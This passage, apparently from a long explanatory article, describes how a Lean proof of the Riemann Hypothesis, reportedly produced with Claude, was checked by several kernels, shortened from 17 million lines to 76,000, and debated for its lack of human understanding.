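∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → riemannZeta s = 0 →
  (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

Each arrow means "implies", and the parts read as follows.

- `∀ s : ℂ` means "for every complex number s".
- `s ≠ 1` leaves out the one point where the zeta function has no value.
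- `riemannZeta s = 0` restricts the claim to zeros of the zeta function.
- `∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)` leaves out the easy zeros. Since n starts at 0, the excluded points are −2, −4, −6 and so on.
- `s.re = 1 / 2` is the conclusion that the real part of s is one half. On natural numbers Lean rounds division down, so 1 / 2 would be 0, but `s.re` is a real number and Lean therefore divides as usual.

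The formal statement excludes s = 1 because a Lean function must return a value for every input, even where the mathematical function is undefined. Lean's division by zero, for example, returns 0. At s = 1 the zeta sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, but Mathlib's formula still returns a number. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the development of this part of Mathlib and treats the zeta function as meaningful only away from 1. Without the exclusion, if the formula returned 0 at s = 1, then 1 would count as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would be false even if Riemann's is true. The formula returns about −0.98, so the exclusion makes no difference, but it saves readers from looking up the value.

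Most of the content is in `riemannZeta`, whose definition is long. A reader doesn't need to study it, because Mathlib also contains proofs that the function equals the infinite sum when the real part of s is above 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties. Head Topics reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, tested the statement in another way, by checking whether the result also yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

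### Which errors the checks ruled out

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) answers all four. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records individual checks and their running times.

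| Check | Result | Error it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Building all 175,187 files | No errors; dozens of people repeated it | Missing files or broken proofs |
| Comparing the exported proofs from different builds | Identical | A result that depends on one person's machine |
| Comparing the Mathlib files with the official copies | All 8,322 identical | A definition secretly changed inside Mathlib |
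| Matching the theorems with a separate challenge file | All five match | A proof of some other statement |
| Axiom audit | Only the three standard axioms | Missing proofs and added assumptions |
| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted every file | A theorem added to Lean's record without a check |
| nanoda | Accepted the export in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | A fault found only in the official kernel |
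| lean4lean | Accepted every file, five of them after a rerun | Some slips in the official kernel's code |
| con-leche | Accepted the export in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | A flaw in Lean's rules or in an unverified checker |

The export is a 61.6-gigabyte plain file that contains the proof but no executable code, so hostile code in the original files couldn't interfere with the checkers that read the export. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on a machine isolated from any network reproduced the file byte for byte. This makes a random hardware error an unlikely explanation for the result.

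A clean build would not have been enough to trust the proof, because Sutherland built the files with Lean 4.33.1. Trail of Bits had found that every stable version up to and including that one contained the bug it used in its joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A proof that used this bug would have compiled but failed the axiom audit.

Some of the checks didn't succeed at first. Five files made lean4lean hit its step limit, but passed after Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that ship with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it contains a kind of inductive type that they don't support. A newer version of con-leche supports it. This matters because con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is consistent.

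The joint statement also lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that checked the export, but ENTER.CO reports that Sutherland's run of the kernel on the export was still unfinished on November 22. Perhaps someone else's run had finished earlier. The discrepancy is minor, since the official kernel had already accepted every file separately and other checkers had accepted the whole export.

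Sutherland used Claude Code to run his checks, and so did Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who independently repeated the main ones. So an Anthropic model helped to check a proof that an Anthropic model had found, a day after the company's shares began trading. The verdicts come from ordinary programs that anyone can run. If readers had to rely on Claude's opinion of the proof instead, its involvement would be a serious weakness. Sutherland published the export, and anyone with a fast machine and about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche check in minutes.

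Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. The evidence is stronger than that, because the file would also have to trigger a bug in each checker. Two checkers did accept the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, but neither had been proved sound, and one was out of date.

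### From 17 million lines to 76,000

People began trying to shorten the proof almost immediately. A volunteer project called rh-trim used software to delete "dead code", meaning theorems that the final results don't depend on. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, this method could remove only about 8% of the lines, and the shortened version never compiled.

The project's analysis of the files suggests why. The final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof, and the rest builds mathematical tools for it, many of them missing from Mathlib. Most of this material is used, so a program that looks for unused theorems has to keep it. For example, a proof might take 1,000 steps to reach a lemma when 10 would do. Removing any one of those steps would break the proof, so someone has to find the 10-step route to shorten it.

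On November 25 Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released a rewritten proof. According to ITHome, he replaced definitions with their full contents to get one long argument, simplified it, and then divided it into definitions again. This exposed repetition that was hard to see while the steps were in separate files. Some parts needed new mathematics. Sernau, for example, found a way to avoid the material related to Vandiver's conjecture, an old problem about the number systems that mathematicians use to study Fermat's Last Theorem.

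The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, less than half a percent of the original. A readable edition has about 300,000 lines, along with explanations and a guide to the files. Claude wrote all the code and documentation for both.

Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his team had checked the compact edition by the following day. All 794 of its files compiled, and its five theorems had the same statements and depended on the same three axioms. The comparator took five hours on its strictest setting, and all six kernels accepted the proof. Waterloo's computers don't permit the comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result.

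The long proof had already passed its checks, so the short one adds little confidence in the theorem, though an exploit hidden in 17 million lines might not have survived such a thorough rewriting. The short proof's main benefits are practical. The long proof took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the short one takes one or two hours on an ordinary computer with 12 processor cores, if Mathlib is already installed, so more people can check it and repeat the check whenever someone repairs a kernel. It will also be easier to maintain as Lean and Mathlib change. Alpöge released his files without a licence, whereas Sernau's version is open source, so others can adapt it.

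A person could also feasibly read a short proof. At 100 lines an hour, the original would take one person about 87 working years, and the compact edition about 19 weeks. That rate is optimistic for dense code. The readable edition is four times as long as the compact one because fewer lines don't automatically make an argument clearer. Sernau acknowledges in the release that no mathematician had read the new proof through and that no paper accompanied it.

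Even so, discovering that a proof doesn't need a difficult ingredient is progress in understanding it. Outsiders can do this too. ITHome quotes an online comment from a user who, when Sernau published, had already rebuilt about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines using GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription.

### Correctness, understanding and recognition

The Lean and Mathlib communities settled whether the theorem is correct. They have no official authority over mathematics, but their certificate is credible because others can repeat the checks behind it. If someone found a relevant flaw in the checkers, the communities would have to withdraw the certificate.

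No organisation can certify that people understand a proof. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called this one "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, also distinguished establishing a theorem from explaining why it is true, as TecnoAndroid reports. He thinks that to explain this one, someone must isolate the essential ideas in the enormous formal proof. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called the four-page note messy and thought Alpöge should have explained the proof better before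 releasing it, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*.

Understanding also comes in degrees. Someone may know the route of the proof, as in the three stages above, but be unable to justify the steps. A specialist may follow every step but not see how to use the method elsewhere. Terence Tao describes proofs as more or less "digested". Torres reports that Tao ranked three results announced on the same day on this scale, from a readable proof about the Euler equations to the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean.

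Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, shows how much work remained. The first version appeared on November 21 with 164 pages, and the second followed a day later with 265. The guide explains how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, supported by two estimates that the guide proves from published theorems. It reduces the inequality to 13 further hypotheses, proves none of them outright, and leaves the rest to the Lean files.

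People can introduce new mistakes when they write such explanations. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to its written proof, so the Lean check may be no evidence that the written argument is correct. Alpöge's release had no written proof, so it couldn't have this mismatch, but a guide to it could contain an error even though the theorem is right.

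A rival manuscript, by contrast, contains ideas that a person can study but doesn't yet prove the generalised hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo wrote the 940-page draft without AI, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, people using AI models had reported problems in it.

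The Clay Mathematics Institute has its own rules for recognizing a proof. Before it considers awarding its million-dollar prize, it requires publication in an eligible outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22, but this did not mean the institute had rejected the proof. If a journal published a paper on the proof in June 2027, the institute could consider the prize in June 2029 at the earliest.

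The two-year wait gives specialists time to find errors in a written proof, which is useful when readers are the only check. It is much less useful for finding errors in a proof that several kernels have accepted, but it may still give people time to work out what the proof contains, who deserves credit for its ideas and how it relates to earlier research.

### Should people use a theorem that nobody understands?

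The best argument for using it is that a user needs only the statement. Mathematicians have proved many results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and those results now hold without the assumption. In 1976, for example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than

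√x · ln x / 8π

For x = 1,000,000, Schoenfeld's bound allows an error of about 550. There are 78,498 primes up to a million and the estimate is about 78,628, so the actual error is about 130. Before November 2026, people could check the bound for particular values of x, but nobody knew whether it held for all of them. Now it is known to hold, because Schoenfeld's argument works whether or not anyone can explain why the theorem it starts from is true.

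The generalised version has similar uses. Gary Miller's test for whether a number n is prime, also from 1976, always gives the right answer if the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. Eric Bach later showed that the test only needs to be run with numbers up to 2(ln n)², which is about 106,000 when n has 100 digits. A different method has worked without any hypothesis since 2002, but Miller's simpler test is now fully guaranteed too.

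Refusing to use the theorem would also be inconsistent, because mathematicians routinely cite results whose proofs they have not read. Here they can rely on a check that anyone can repeat, which is better evidence of correctness than most published theorems have. The 1979 objection that a proof needs a community of readers is weaker in this case, since dozens of people reproduced the check within a day.

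The arguments against mostly concern what a bare statement can't provide. People prize a solution to a problem like this partly because they expect it to reveal new methods or connections. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a correct and understood proof would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone", according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The certificate supplies only the correctness. Buzzard said more bluntly that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", as quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026).

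There is also a risk that people will stop once they have the certificate. If researchers gain jobs and press coverage by proving a theorem first, few will spend years explaining a machine's proof. McBurnett reports that Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". This risk is a reason to change what mathematicians reward, but not to avoid using Schoenfeld's bound in the meantime.

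Anyone using Alpöge's theorem has to be careful about its exact statement. A special case of a conjecture by Emil Artin is that, for infinitely many primes p, the decimal digits of 1/p repeat only after p − 1 places, as the six digits of 1/7 = 0.142857142857… do. Christopher Hooley proved this in 1967 by assuming the Riemann hypothesis for a wider family of functions than Dirichlet's. Alpöge's theorem doesn't cover that family, so Hooley's proof still depends on an unproved assumption. Someone who had heard only that "the generalised Riemann hypothesis" was now a theorem could easily think that Hooley's assumption had been proved.

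Alpöge expects the method to extend to a wider version of the hypothesis. The Lean certificate doesn't support this prediction, because it covers only five specific theorems, not the method used to prove them. Specialists who understood the argument could judge how far it extends, but others will have to wait for another proof.
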